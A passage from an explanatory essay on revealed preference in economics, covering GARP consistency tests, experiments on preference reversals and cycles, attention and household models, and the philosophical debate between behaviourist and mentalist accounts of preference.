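Each day she could have bought the other basket and kept a dollar, so each purchase reveals a strict preference that contradicts the other.

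*Afriat's efficiency index* measures how serious the contradiction is. The observer picks a number *e* between 0 and 1, and infers that she preferred her purchase to another basket only if that basket would have cost at most *e* times what she spent. If *e* is 1, this is the ordinary test, and lowering it discards the comparisons in which she would have saved least. Demuynck and Hjertstrand define the index as the highest *e* at which the purchases satisfy GARP. In this example, the limit on each day is 5*e* and the other basket costs 4, so both strict preferences remain whenever *e* is above 0.8. At 0.8, the other basket costs exactly the limit and she could be indifferent between the two, so her index is 0.8.

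The index can also measure waste. If Friday's choice shows what she really prefers, then on Monday she could have had a better basket for 4 dollars, so she wasted a fifth of her money.

A single severe contradiction can determine the whole index. If she makes 23 other purchases that don't conflict with anything, her index is still 0.8. Houtman and Maks proposed counting the largest set of purchases that are consistent with one another, which gives her 24 out of 25. Varian let *e* differ between purchases, so it only has to fall to just under 0.8 for Monday and can stay at 1 for the rest. Echenique, Lee and Shum asked how much a trader could make by exploiting her, as in a money pump. The trader could gain a dollar from each of the two conflicting purchases, for a total of 20 per cent of the 10 dollars she spent on them.

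### Would random choices have failed?

Suppose a second shopper faces the same prices but divides her 5 dollars at random, with every division equally likely. Her purchases contradict each other only if she spends less than a third of her money on tea on Monday, when tea is cheap, and less than a third on coffee on Friday, when coffee is cheap. The chance of both is ⅓ × ⅓, or one in nine, so eight out of nine random shoppers would pass.

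The *power* of a test is the probability that someone without a stable ranking would fail it. Economists usually calculate it for random choices like these, as Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. This test has a power of only 0.11. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a measure called *predictive success*, which is the actual pass rate minus the pass rate expected from random choices. If 90 per cent of real shoppers passed this test, its predictive success would be 0.90 − 0.89, or about 0.01. If only half of them passed a test with a power of 0.99, its predictive success would be 0.49, and the result would be much better evidence that shoppers have rankings, despite the lower pass rate.

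### Children and Dutch adults

In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) tested 7-year-olds, 11-year-olds and university students. Each participant chose from 11 menus that combined crisps and juice in different amounts. About three-quarters of the 7-year-olds violated GARP at least once, compared with a little over a third of the 11-year-olds and about the same share of the students.

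The 7-year-olds were still far more consistent than random choosers. Harbaugh and colleagues also found that children who were better at mathematics were no more consistent than other children. Whatever ability the test measures seems to develop early and then level off, at least for choices between two familiar snacks.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) asked each member of a panel of Dutch adults to make 25 decisions under risk. In each round, participants divided tokens between a blue account and a red one, and each account was equally likely to be the one that paid out. The computer drew a new budget line at random every time, which changed the exchange rate between blue and red tokens. The 25 decisions form 300 pairs, and any pair could contain a contradiction, so the test is far more powerful than one with two purchases.

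Silverman (2015), who worked on the experiment, reports Afriat's index for 1,182 people. The average was 0.881 and the median 0.930. A quarter scored 0.998 or higher, so a utility function fits their choices almost perfectly. A tenth scored 0.676 or lower, which means they wasted about a third or more of their budget in the sense above.

Choi and colleagues found that men were more consistent than women, and younger people more consistent than older ones. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had, on average, 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth than others with similar incomes, education and families. Poor decisions may have cost some of the less consistent households money. But the experiment didn't change anyone's consistency, so it can't rule out that something else affects both consistency and wealth.

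A high score doesn't show that someone chose well. Suppose a participant puts every token into the blue account in every round. He gets a perfect score because he always maximises the number of blue tokens. But in some rounds he could have either 50 blue tokens or 100 red ones. Both accounts are equally likely to pay, so he gives up a prize twice as large for no reason.

### Tests with many goods

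Random choices become more likely to pass GARP as the number of goods grows, and supermarket shoppers choose between thousands of goods.

The tea and coffee example shows why if we replace tea with ten goods that cost $1 on Monday and $2 on Friday, and coffee with ten goods that cost $2 on Monday and $1 on Friday. A random shopper still contradicts herself only if she spends less than a third of her money on the cheap goods on both days. The chance that she spends so little on them on a given day was one in three with two goods, but it falls to about 6.5 per cent with 20, because she usually spreads her money over many goods. Fewer than one random shopper in 200 would therefore contradict herself.

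*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that this happens in general. If the number of purchases is fixed and relative prices continue to vary, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as goods are added. Every cycle includes at least one step like those in the example, where the shopper must spend unusually little on a large group of goods. Most ways of dividing a budget among many goods are too even for that, just as most long runs of coin tosses contain about as many heads as tails.

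Simulations used prices that varied as much as those paid by 2,100 households in Denver. With ten purchases, random choices among nine goods passed more than 90 per cent of the time. More purchases helped only a little. With 50, random choices among 20 goods still passed 95 per cent of the time. If the Dutch experiment had used 20 accounts instead of two, about 60 per cent of random choosers would have passed.

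An economist can make the test stricter by assuming that preferences are *separable*, so that how a shopper trades tea against coffee doesn't depend on how much shampoo she has. Her purchases then have to satisfy GARP within each group of goods as well as overall. For ten purchases of 24 goods, Crawford and Tian found that random choices passed the ordinary test 99.96 per cent of the time. Dividing the goods into six groups of four reduced this to at most 7 per cent. But a shopper who failed the stricter test might still have a consistent ranking that isn't separable.

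Consistent supermarket purchases are weak evidence that shoppers maximise anything. Experiments with two goods are much better tests, but they involve simpler decisions than most people make when shopping.

### Preference reversals

Psychologists have looked for contradictions more directly, by designing choices that they expected people to get wrong. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later used pairs like this:

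| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16.00 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Suppose someone who chooses the safe bet would sell it for 4 dollars and the long shot for 6. If she finds each bet exactly as good as its price, then she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, finds the long shot as good as 6 dollars, prefers 6 dollars to 4, and finds 4 dollars as good as the safe bet. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can fit them. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

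Grether and Plott set out in 1979 to show that the effect didn't matter for economics. They expected it to disappear when people played for real money, but those who chose the safe bet still priced the long shot higher about 70 per cent of the time. The opposite reversal happened only about 13 per cent of the time, so random mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference.

To get honest prices, experimenters asked each person for the lowest sum she would accept for a bet, then drew an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she received the offer, and otherwise she played the bet. Someone who ranks lotteries by expected utility does best to name her true price. But in 1987, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed that this may not hold for someone who violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Such a person could have a transitive ranking and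 still choose one bet while naming a higher price for the other.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the cause in 1990. They used the stated prices only to decide which of two bets a person would play, which avoids Karni and Safra's problem. They also offered a sure sum between the two prices, such as 5 dollars in the example. If the person's preferences form a cycle, she should take the long shot over 5 dollars and 5 dollars over the safe bet. If she takes 5 dollars over the long shot, her price of 6 dollars was too high. About a tenth of the reversals were cycles, and about two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot.

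One explanation for why people sometimes choose one bet but put a higher price on another is that they pay more attention to the size of the prize when they have to name a sum of money. If so, a person's choices and prices can each be consistent, yet rank the bets differently. An observer who infers her utility function from prices alone may then predict her choices wrongly.

### Tversky's cycles

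Tversky had tried in 1969 to produce cycles using choices alone. He used these five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as a sector of a wheel, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He suspected that people would ignore this small difference and take the bigger prize, choosing *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *d* and *d* over *e*. But the difference in chances between *a* and *e* is easy to see, so they might choose *e* over *a*.

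Tversky gave 18 students a preliminary test, kept eight who seemed prone to choosing in cycles, and offered them each pair of options 20 times. Most of the eight did choose in a cycle, taking each option in it over the next more than half of the time. The result shows that some people can be led into cycles, but it gives little indication of how common cycles are, since Tversky selected his participants for them.

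Even for those eight people, the evidence is weaker than it looked. If someone is equally likely to take either gamble in a pair, she has about a one-in-four chance of taking the one that fits the cycle at least 12 times out of 20, so some of the majorities could be due to chance. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation for only one of the eight.

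Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a deeper objection in 2011. Suppose the café customer's tastes change with her mood, and she has each of these rankings on a third of the days:

| Mood | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepy | Tea | Coffee | Milk |
| Busy | Coffee | Milk | Tea |
| Hungry | Milk | Tea | Coffee |

A person chooses tea over coffee on two-thirds of days, coffee over milk on two-thirds, and milk over tea on two-thirds. Her choices form a cycle by Tversky's standard, even though her ranking of the three drinks is transitive every day.

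A stricter test can distinguish her from someone whose preferences really are cyclic. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "tea over coffee", "coffee over milk" and "milk over tea", so however often she changes her ranking, the frequencies of those three choices can add up to at most 2. Hers add up to exactly 2. If she made each choice three-quarters of the time, they would add up to 2.25, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain them. Regenwetter and his colleagues used tests of this kind to re-examine Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the supposed cycles were compatible with transitive rankings that vary.

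This explanation preserves transitivity, but an observer who accepts it gives up the assumption that one utility function underlies all the choices.

### Majorities and households

The same table can describe three people voting on what to serve at a party. If each person has a different ranking from the table, tea beats coffee by two votes to one, coffee beats milk, and milk beats tea. The group therefore has no complete and transitive ranking, even though each voter does. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

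The voters could also be considerations within one person. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Partner A was the most intelligent, followed by B and then C. B was the best looking, followed by C and then A. C was the richest, followed by A and then B. Someone who takes whichever partner is better in two of the three respects will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Seventeen of the students made these three choices.

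A household can look inconsistent even when each member chooses consistently and they never vote on anything. Suppose a couple made the purchases of (1, 2) on Monday and (2, 1) on Friday, which had an efficiency index of 0.8. Ann drinks only coffee and Ben only tea. On Monday Ann has 4 of the 5 dollars and buys two kilos of coffee, while Ben buys a kilo of tea with the remaining dollar. On Friday Ben has the 4 dollars and buys two kilos of tea, and Ann buys a kilo of coffee. Each spends everything on the drink they like, so each has an index of 1.

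Economists call this a *collective* model. Each member has a utility function, and the couple never chooses an arrangement when another would make one of them better off and neither worse off. The weight given to each member's wishes may change with prices and income. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a test in which the observer looks for a way to divide the household's purchases so that each member's share satisfies GARP. Shared goods such as heating need another step, because both members benefit from the same units. If heating costs 3 dollars a unit, the last unit might be worth 2 dollars to Ann and 1 dollar to Ben. The observer has to find personal prices like these that add up to the actual price.

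The model explains more because it is less restrictive. Two purchases alone can never refute it, since an observer can always suppose that Ann got everything on one day and Ben got everything on the other. To learn who got what, the observer needs more purchases or other information, such as a record of who wore the clothes. Some economists use the marriage market. They assume that people marry for what they can buy, so Ann would have left Ben for Carl if she could have done so and if she and Carl could then have afforded more than the two of them now consume. Since she stayed, the observer can rule out some ways of dividing the household's purchases. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand acknowledge, people also marry for other reasons.

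### Several rankings used in turn

One person may also use different rankings for different menus. Luce and Raiffa's restaurant customer, who switches from fish to steak when frogs' legs appear on the menu, could be using one ranking for ordinary restaurants and another for good ones. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler say that a set of rankings explains someone's choices if, for every menu, her choice is the best option according to at least one ranking in the set.

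With enough rankings, we can explain any pattern of choice. Suppose someone chooses among ten drinks and, when all ten are available, chooses something other than milk. For each of the nine other drinks, we can use a ranking that puts that drink first and milk second. If she chooses one of the nine, the ranking with that drink first explains her choice. If she chooses milk, at least one other drink must be unavailable, and the ranking with that drink first explains her choice, because milk is the next best option. Nine rankings are therefore enough to explain any pattern of choice among ten drinks, and two are enough for three drinks.

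An explanation with two rankings is therefore informative only if there are many options and the choices could easily have required more than two. Even then, to predict the agent's next choice, the observer has to know which ranking she will use, as we do for the restaurant customer.

A model in which the rankings have fixed roles makes firmer predictions. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first eliminates any hotel that is both more expensive and has fewer stars than another, and then chooses among the rest by a more complicated rule. Suppose she is considering hotels by the beach, the harbour and the station:

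| Available hotels | Choice |
|---|---|
| Beach and station | Beach |
| Harbour and beach | Harbour |
| Station and harbour | Station |
| All three | Harbour |

Offered two hotels at a time, a traveller chooses the station hotel over the harbour hotel, the harbour hotel over the beach hotel, and the beach hotel over the station hotel. Offered all three, she chooses the harbour hotel. Suppose she follows a procedure in which she first rules out any option that another on the menu eliminates, then picks her favourite of the rest. The beach hotel must then have eliminated the station hotel, because otherwise adding it to the menu would have left her choosing either the station hotel or the beach hotel. It follows that she will never choose the station hotel from a menu that includes the beach hotel. Rubinstein and Salant prove that choices fit this procedure exactly when every prediction of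 this kind holds.

Another model combines one ranking with a habit of choosing impulsively. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, suppose that a person sometimes thinks and takes her highest-ranked option. The rest of the time she picks at random, with a chance proportional to how attractive each option is at a glance. Suppose the café customer ranks tea first, coffee second and milk third, and thinks a fifth of the time. Coffee catches her eye twice as often as either tea or milk. She then orders as follows:

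| Menu | Tea | Coffee | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee | 7/15 | 8/15 | – |
| Coffee and milk | – | 11/15 | 4/15 |
| All three | 6/15 | 6/15 | 3/15 |

A person who ranks tea above coffee may still choose coffee more than half of the time. An observer who took her more frequent choice as her preference would be wrong.

The observer can do better with the model. When all three drinks are available, thinking always leads her to tea, so she orders coffee and milk only on impulse. She orders coffee twice as often as milk, which shows that coffee is twice as attractive at a glance. If she were offered only coffee and milk and always acted on impulse, she would order milk a third of the time. She actually orders it 4/15 of the time, which is four-fifths of a third, so she must act on impulse four-fifths of the time. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that if someone's choices fit the model, her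 choices from menus of two and three options are enough to determine her ranking, how attractive each option is and how often she thinks. This result assumes that impulsive choices follow this exact rule.

### Options that she never considered

People may overlook options, such as lemonade at the bottom of a menu board. An observer who places no limits on what they overlook can't learn anything about their preferences from their choices. As Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) explain in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, a person might have noticed only the option she chose. Any ranking of the options would then fit her choices, even one that puts everything she chose at the bottom.

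To learn about preferences, the observer has to assume something about attention. In 2012, Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay assumed that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change which other options she notices. Suppose a customer chooses tea from a menu of tea, coffee and lemonade, but chooses coffee when the menu has only tea and coffee. If she hadn't noticed the lemonade, she would still have chosen tea after it was removed. So she did notice it, and since she chose tea, she prefers tea to lemonade.

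Under the standard theory, her choices violate alpha, so no ranking fits them. Under the attention model, a single preference can fit them, but the observer doesn't learn how she ranks tea against coffee, because she may have overlooked the coffee when she chose tea.

Cheung and colleagues study customers who see advertisements or recommendations. In their model, a displayed option sometimes fails to attract a customer's attention, and sometimes stops her from considering other options. Suppose a café puts a sign for lemonade, a customer's favourite drink, beside the till every day. If she orders lemonade on only a tenth of her visits, the sign caught her attention on at most a tenth of them, because she would have ordered lemonade whenever she thought of it.

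The observer needs a further assumption to show that the sign has some effect. One such assumption is that, without signs, adding a drink to the board never makes her more likely to think of only a particular set of the old drinks. Suppose the café adds hot chocolate, which she likes better than coffee. She then orders coffee only when she hasn't thought of hot chocolate, so under this assumption adding it can't make her more likely to order coffee. If she does order coffee more often, something other than her usual habits of attention must be responsible. Cheung and colleagues use such increases to calculate a minimum for how often the signs caught her attention.

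### Sen's argument from commitment

Sen argued that even when a ranking fits a person's choices, it may differ from how she would rank the outcomes by how well each serves her.

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Adam and Eve's game of hawk and dove. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for Adam and for Eve, in that order:

| | Eve plays dove | Eve plays hawk |
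|---|---|---|
| Adam plays dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Adam plays hawk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Playing hawk better serves each player's own advantage. But suppose both think it wrong to take advantage of someone who may be cooperating, and so both play dove. Each gets 3 instead of the 2 they would get if both played hawk. An observer who infers preferences from their moves might conclude that Adam would rather cooperate with Eve than exploit her. In Sen's view, he may still rank exploiting her higher and simply not act on that ranking, in which case both players do better by their own rankings than if they had followed them.

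Sen later called this motive *commitment* and distinguished it from *sympathy*. If Adam would feel miserable about hurting Eve, his concern for her is sympathy. It affects his own welfare, so playing dove may be best for him after all. If he expects to feel fine about hurting her but plays dove because he thinks he should, he acts from commitment, and his choice is not the one that best serves his own welfare.

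Sen (1977) argued in *Rational Fools* that economists had hidden this possibility by defining a person's utility as whatever her choices maximise. On that definition, he wrote, you can "hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency". This is as true of an altruist as of an egoist, so it doesn't support the idea that people are selfish.

In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller asked people to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger, and varied how much a token was worth to each person. More than 98 per cent of participants made choices that fitted a utility function exactly or very nearly, but only about a quarter simply maximised their own money. For most of the others, a utility function that fits their choices has to include the stranger's payment. The function doesn't show whether they gave out of sympathy, out of commitment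 or because they wanted to look generous.

### Hausman's reply

Hausman denies that commitment makes people act against their preferences. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), he argues that economists use "preference" to mean a ranking of alternatives that takes into account everything the agent considers relevant to the choice. If moral commitments influence what Adam does, they are already part of the ranking. Adam ranks the outcomes one way by his own advantage and another way overall, and only the overall ranking is his preference in the economist's sense.

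On this view, the table above shows how good each outcome is for the players, but not their preferences. If Adam would play dove even knowing that Eve had played dove, he prefers cooperating with her to exploiting her, all things considered. If he would also play dove knowing that she had played hawk, he prefers being exploited to both of them playing hawk. With those preferences, dove is his best move whatever Eve does, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

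Hausman's main reason is that economists assume that preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, determine what people choose. They couldn't assume this if commitments were a separate influence. Sen's approach would require them to say, for every choice, whether the agent acted on her preferences or something else.

This reply works only because Hausman agrees with Sen that preferring something doesn't imply being better off with it. In his example, Abigail can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while knowing that it won't affect her, or even that a Democratic majority would be better for her. So an economist who adopts Hausman's definition can't infer from Adam's choice of dove that it benefits him, which is the inference Sen most wanted to block.

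Hausman calls his definition a modelling choice and accepts that it differs from how most people use the word. It is convenient for predicting whether Adam will cooperate again. As Hausman also says, it is less useful for explaining how Adam decided, because it merges the considerations he had to weigh against each other. Sen's approach keeps them separate, which matters if different things affect them. For example, a fine for playing hawk changes Adam's advantage, while learning that Eve cheated someone else may weaken his commitment to her.

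An observer who sees only Adam's moves can't test Sen's account against Hausman's. Sen could say that Adam ranks his options by advantage and that a commitment overrides this ranking, while Hausman could say that Adam has a single ranking that includes the commitment.

### What passing a test shows

By Afriat's theorem, someone whose purchases satisfy GARP behaves as if she were maximising a utility function. This doesn't imply that anything in her mind corresponds to that function, or that she maximises anything.

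In 1962 the economist Gary Becker gave the example of a large crowd of shoppers who divide their money between tea and coffee at random. On average they spend half on each, so when the price of tea doubles, the average shopper buys half as much tea, as demand theory predicts. At any prices, the crowd's average purchases exactly match those of a shopper who maximises the number of kilos of tea multiplied by the number of kilos of coffee. Yet nobody in the crowd is maximising anything, and at the prices in the first example, one in nine shoppers makes contradictory choices.

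Even a person whose choices fit a utility function may value the opposite of what it implies. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a man who knows what would make him happy but has a mental fault that makes him always choose whatever would make him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent, so his efficiency index is 1. An observer could use them to predict what he will do next, but anyone who used them to pick him a present would choose the thing he wanted least. Armstrong and Mindermann's more general result is that any goals fit any behaviour, given a suitable way of pursuing them. If the man complained about everything he chose, the observer would have some reason to suspect the fault, but that evidence would come from his complaints rather than his choices.

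## Is a preference more than a pattern in choices?

Behaviourists and mentalists about preference disagree about a man who always chooses whatever would make him least happy. A behaviourist will say that he prefers, in the economist's sense, what he takes. A mentalist can say that he prefers what he rejects, and that some fault stops those preferences from producing his choices. They can agree about what he will choose next while disagreeing about what explains his choices and what evidence besides his choices an economist should use.

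### Economics without psychology

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended behaviourism in a 2008 chapter called "The Case for Mindless Economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it:

- Economists should test their theories only against evidence about people's choices.
- An economic theory has no content beyond what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent.
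- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

Gul and Pesendorfer can accept that people have minds. They deny only that mental states belong in economics.

The best reason for defining preference without referring to mental processes is that people choose in many different ways. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, mentions habit, impulse, long deliberation, a sense of obligation and careful calculation. Psychologists disagree about how people choose, but they agree that the process varies with the circumstances. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and other primates, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If a preference is only a pattern in choices, the same theory covers every consistent chooser, and economists can use it without waiting for psychologists to agree.

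Dietrich and List reply that other sciences don't work under Gul and Pesendorfer's restrictions. The evidence available to a science can grow. Physicists, for example, detected the Higgs boson long after they had predicted it. A theory can also be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Whether people maximise anything is also an empirical question. Herbert Simon proposed that they look for an option that is good enough.

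These replies remove some reasons for excluding mental states from economics, but don't show that economists need them. Dietrich and List offer another argument for that. Suppose Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. An economist explains this by his preference for drinking coffee and his belief that the café has coffee and his office doesn't. Economists' best theories of individual decisions all include something that plays the role of a preference or a belief. Scientists normally accept that whatever their best theory requires is real, unless they have reason to doubt the theory, which is why physicists believe in electrons. So economists should accept, at least provisionally, that preferences and beliefs are real.

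The proviso is the weak point, because economists have reasons to doubt parts of their theory, such as the preference reversals in experiments with bets. Dietrich and List can answer that a simplified theory may still describe something real, as a physicist's simplified model of a volcano does. But that answer doesn't cover every case in which a utility function fits. Becker's crowd of random shoppers behaves on average like one shopper who maximises utility, though no such shopper exists. The argument supports belief in preferences only where they are part of the best explanation of what someone does.

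### Coffee on most days, tea before a meeting

Mentalists often say that preferences and beliefs explain choices in the way we ordinarily explain people's actions. Thoma accepts that economists may want such explanations but argues that the preferences in their theory can't directly provide them.

She gives the example of her own morning drink. One day she has coffee and the next day tea, although both are available each time. Her flatmate can easily explain that she likes the taste of coffee better, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm.

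Fitting a ranking to her choices is harder. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", she prefers each to the other. She isn't indifferent, because on either day she would have made the same choice even if it had been slightly less convenient. The economist has to describe the options in more detail, such as "coffee on a morning with no meeting, when she isn't late and there is enough left for her flatmate". The theory's preferences are between options like these, whereas the flatmate explains her choices using only simple desires, for the taste of coffee and for calm nerves.

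Thoma argues that a preference between such detailed options explains very little. Suppose a child swaps one picture card of a mythical creature for another. If we ask why and she says "because I preferred it", we will think she is making fun of us. We wanted to know whether the new card was prettier, completed a set or would help her in a game. An economist who watched many swaps might work this out from the pattern, but he could do so just as well if her preference were nothing more than that pattern.

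People may also lack these detailed preferences. On an ordinary morning Thoma is half asleep and thinks only of coffee. She has never compared the two drinks with all the circumstances specified. Her choices are still consistent, because the thought of a meeting would stop her from choosing coffee if she had one. She also chooses for a reason, and chooses well by her own standards. A behaviourist's theory applies to her, unlike a theory that requires people to have formed detailed rankings.

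Thoma mainly argues against Hausman's view that preferences are all-things-considered rankings. Hausman admits that having such a complete ranking would be a "remarkable intellectual achievement". A mentalist could reply that the ranking needn't be conscious. Perhaps some process in Thoma's mind weighs taste against nerves without her noticing, and her preference is the result. Thoma answers that the result could simply be her choice. Adding a mental state between the weighing and the choice explains nothing more, so a simpler theory would leave it out.

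This is a convincing argument that people rarely rank detailed options in their heads. But it doesn't show that nothing in Thoma corresponds to her preference, since something about her makes her switch to tea before a meeting.

### Can a pattern explain the choices that make it up?

Suppose an economist says that the café customer ordered tea because she prefers tea to coffee. If her preference is only her pattern of choosing tea, this seems to mean that she chose tea because she chooses tea. Binmore, a behaviourist, accepts that preferences don't cause choices. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2023) quotes a passage in which he uses the name "Causal Utility Fallacy" for the idea that someone chooses an option because it has more utility. On his view, we assign the option more utility because she chooses it. Many philosophers see this as a reason to reject behaviourism,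 because economists do use preferences to explain choices.

Vredenburgh (2020) replied in an earlier paper, *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, that the objection assumes the wrong view of explanation. On a *unificationist* view, we explain something by showing how it fits into a pattern with many other things. Thoma finds the same idea in the economist Ian Little, who in 1949 compared a preference ordering to a map of England. Cartographers make the map using only the terrain, but Little thought it still explains the terrain.

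This answers the charge of circularity. A ranking of the café's drinks determines what the customer would choose from every menu she could face, so learning that her order of tea follows from the ranking tells us much more than that she ordered tea. But the ranking doesn't identify what caused her to order it, so a unificationist has to hold that an explanation can be good without identifying a cause.

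Some defenders of behaviourism have tried to find the cause of a choice among the agent's other choices. On one account of causation, A causes B if changing A, and nothing else that affects B, would change B. Beck applies this to someone who chooses coffee over tea, and who also chooses "coffee if a coin lands heads, otherwise nothing" over the same gamble with tea. Suppose we changed only her first choice, so that she reached for the coffee but ended up with the tea, which Beck compares to a scene in the Marx Brothers' film *Duck Soup* where a lemonade seller keeps reaching for his own hat and ending up with another. She would still choose the gamble with coffee. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever produces them, such as her taste for coffee. So neither choice causes the other, and a mentalist can say that her preference is their common cause.

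Vredenburgh's later defence is more successful because it uses dispositions to explain something other than the choices that make them up. Her example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal stays where it is if the share of its neighbours that are its own kind is at least some threshold, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square that meets the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a dog with eight neighbours stays if four of them are dogs and moves if only three are. When the groups are about the same size and all the animals have the same threshold, they end up randomly mixed if the threshold is below a third and segregated if it is above. So they can end up segregated even if every animal would accept being in a local minority.

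The threshold is only a rule about when to move. Dogs might follow it because they dislike cats, or because they want a mixed neighbourhood with enough dogs. The grid looks the same in either case. Vredenburgh concludes that an explanation citing only the rule is better than one citing the dogs' motives, because it is more general and leaves out what makes no difference.

She adds that an agent's surroundings sometimes matter more than its psychology. Simon described an ant that takes a complicated path across a beach because the beach is complicated, not because the ant is. Similarly, a firm in a competitive market may have to pursue profit to survive, whatever its managers want.

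Vredenburgh shows that behavioural dispositions can help to cause things. But here they explain the pattern of settlement on the grid, which isn't part of any dog's disposition to move, so the explanation isn't circular. She allows that a psychological explanation is often better for one person's choice of one option. If we know the customer's reasons for ordering tea, we may be able to explain what she does when the café adds a drink she has never seen. A behaviourist can therefore explain segregation and still have no causal explanation of why the customer ordered tea.

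### Causes without a mechanism

Beck thinks economists can have causal explanations without giving up what attracts them to behaviourism. He defends *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, much as a clock is anything that keeps time, whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

On the functionalist view, a preference is a real state that helps to cause choices, but the economist doesn't have to know what it consists of. Beck finds that functionalism shares the advantages Thoma claims for behaviourism. Economics can remain separate from neuroscience, and economists don't have to trust any particular theory of how people decide. Their own theory can also apply to very different choosers, because different mechanisms can play the same role.

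Thoma rejected functionalism because the detailed preferences in economics don't play the role of everyday desires. Beck questions whether they must, since economic theory can specify the role itself. On this view, Thoma's preference is the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before a meeting. She needn't be aware of all of it, and the part that responds to meetings can be inactive on most mornings.

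Beck also argues that functionalists can say more about causes. On this view, saying that someone has certain preferences and credences means that whatever produces her choices can produce all the choices those preferences and credences imply. This rules out many mechanisms but leaves more than one possible. Suppose an economist sees Thoma only on days without meetings and gives her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function summarises everything he has seen her do, but it is false as a claim about what produces her choices, because it rules out a mechanism that responds to meetings, as hers does.

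This example works only against behaviourists who identify preferences with actual choices. Most behaviourists also count what a person *would* choose, so they would agree that the function is wrong, because she would choose tea before a meeting. The remaining disagreement is small. A behaviourist says that she is disposed to choose tea before meetings, and Beck adds that some state of hers makes this true and that this state is her preference. Few behaviourists would deny that there is such a state, but calling it her preference lets Beck say that her preference caused her choice.

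Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, comes close to the same position but rejects both labels. He holds that a preference is a disposition to choose that depends on the agent's beliefs, and that different mechanisms can produce such a disposition. He compares "preference" with "force" in physics, which covers both gravity and electromagnetism although physicists need a separate theory for each. Cyclic preferences, for example, may come from how one person compares gambles or from how a committee votes, and no theory of human psychology is likely to cover both. Guala therefore leaves psychologists to explain people's preferences and economists to use preferences to explain behaviour.

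Guala suspects that functionalists have made mentalism too easy to accept, because it is hard to see why economists would have fought over a view that requires so little. Functionalists hoped to understand the mind without studying the brain in detail, as one can understand a program without opening the computer, but behavioural economists want their colleagues to study the mind's inner workings. Guala thinks the real dispute is about how much psychology economists should use, and that a definition of "mental state" can't settle it. He is right that the definition can't settle it, but Beck could agree, since a functionalist may study the mechanism or leave it alone.

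### Which attitudes come first?

Ann took her umbrella when her credence in rain was 0.3 and carrying the umbrella was worth 8 to her. Those numbers might describe states of mind that produced her preference, or they might only be a convenient way of writing it down.

Most behaviourists take preferences to summarise choices, and credences and utilities to summarise preferences. Thoma notes that a behaviourist about preference could still regard credences and utilities as real degrees of belief and desire. She objects that the credences and utilities in the theory concern the same detailed outcomes as its preferences, so people often lack them too. She does not object to degrees of belief about simpler matters. Her view therefore has room for two kinds of belief: the real ones that economists need to describe an agent's options, under her "limited mentalism", and the probabilities in the model,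 which only summarise choices.

Hausman reverses the order, holding that the customer's evaluations of the drinks, together with her beliefs, determine how she ranks gambles. Beck points out that, on Hausman's reading of the independence condition, the customer prefers the gamble with coffee to the one with tea *because* she prefers coffee. Some economists read it the other way round, so that her preferences between gambles determine her preferences between drinks. The condition itself requires only that she have one preference if and only if she has the other, so it fits both readings.

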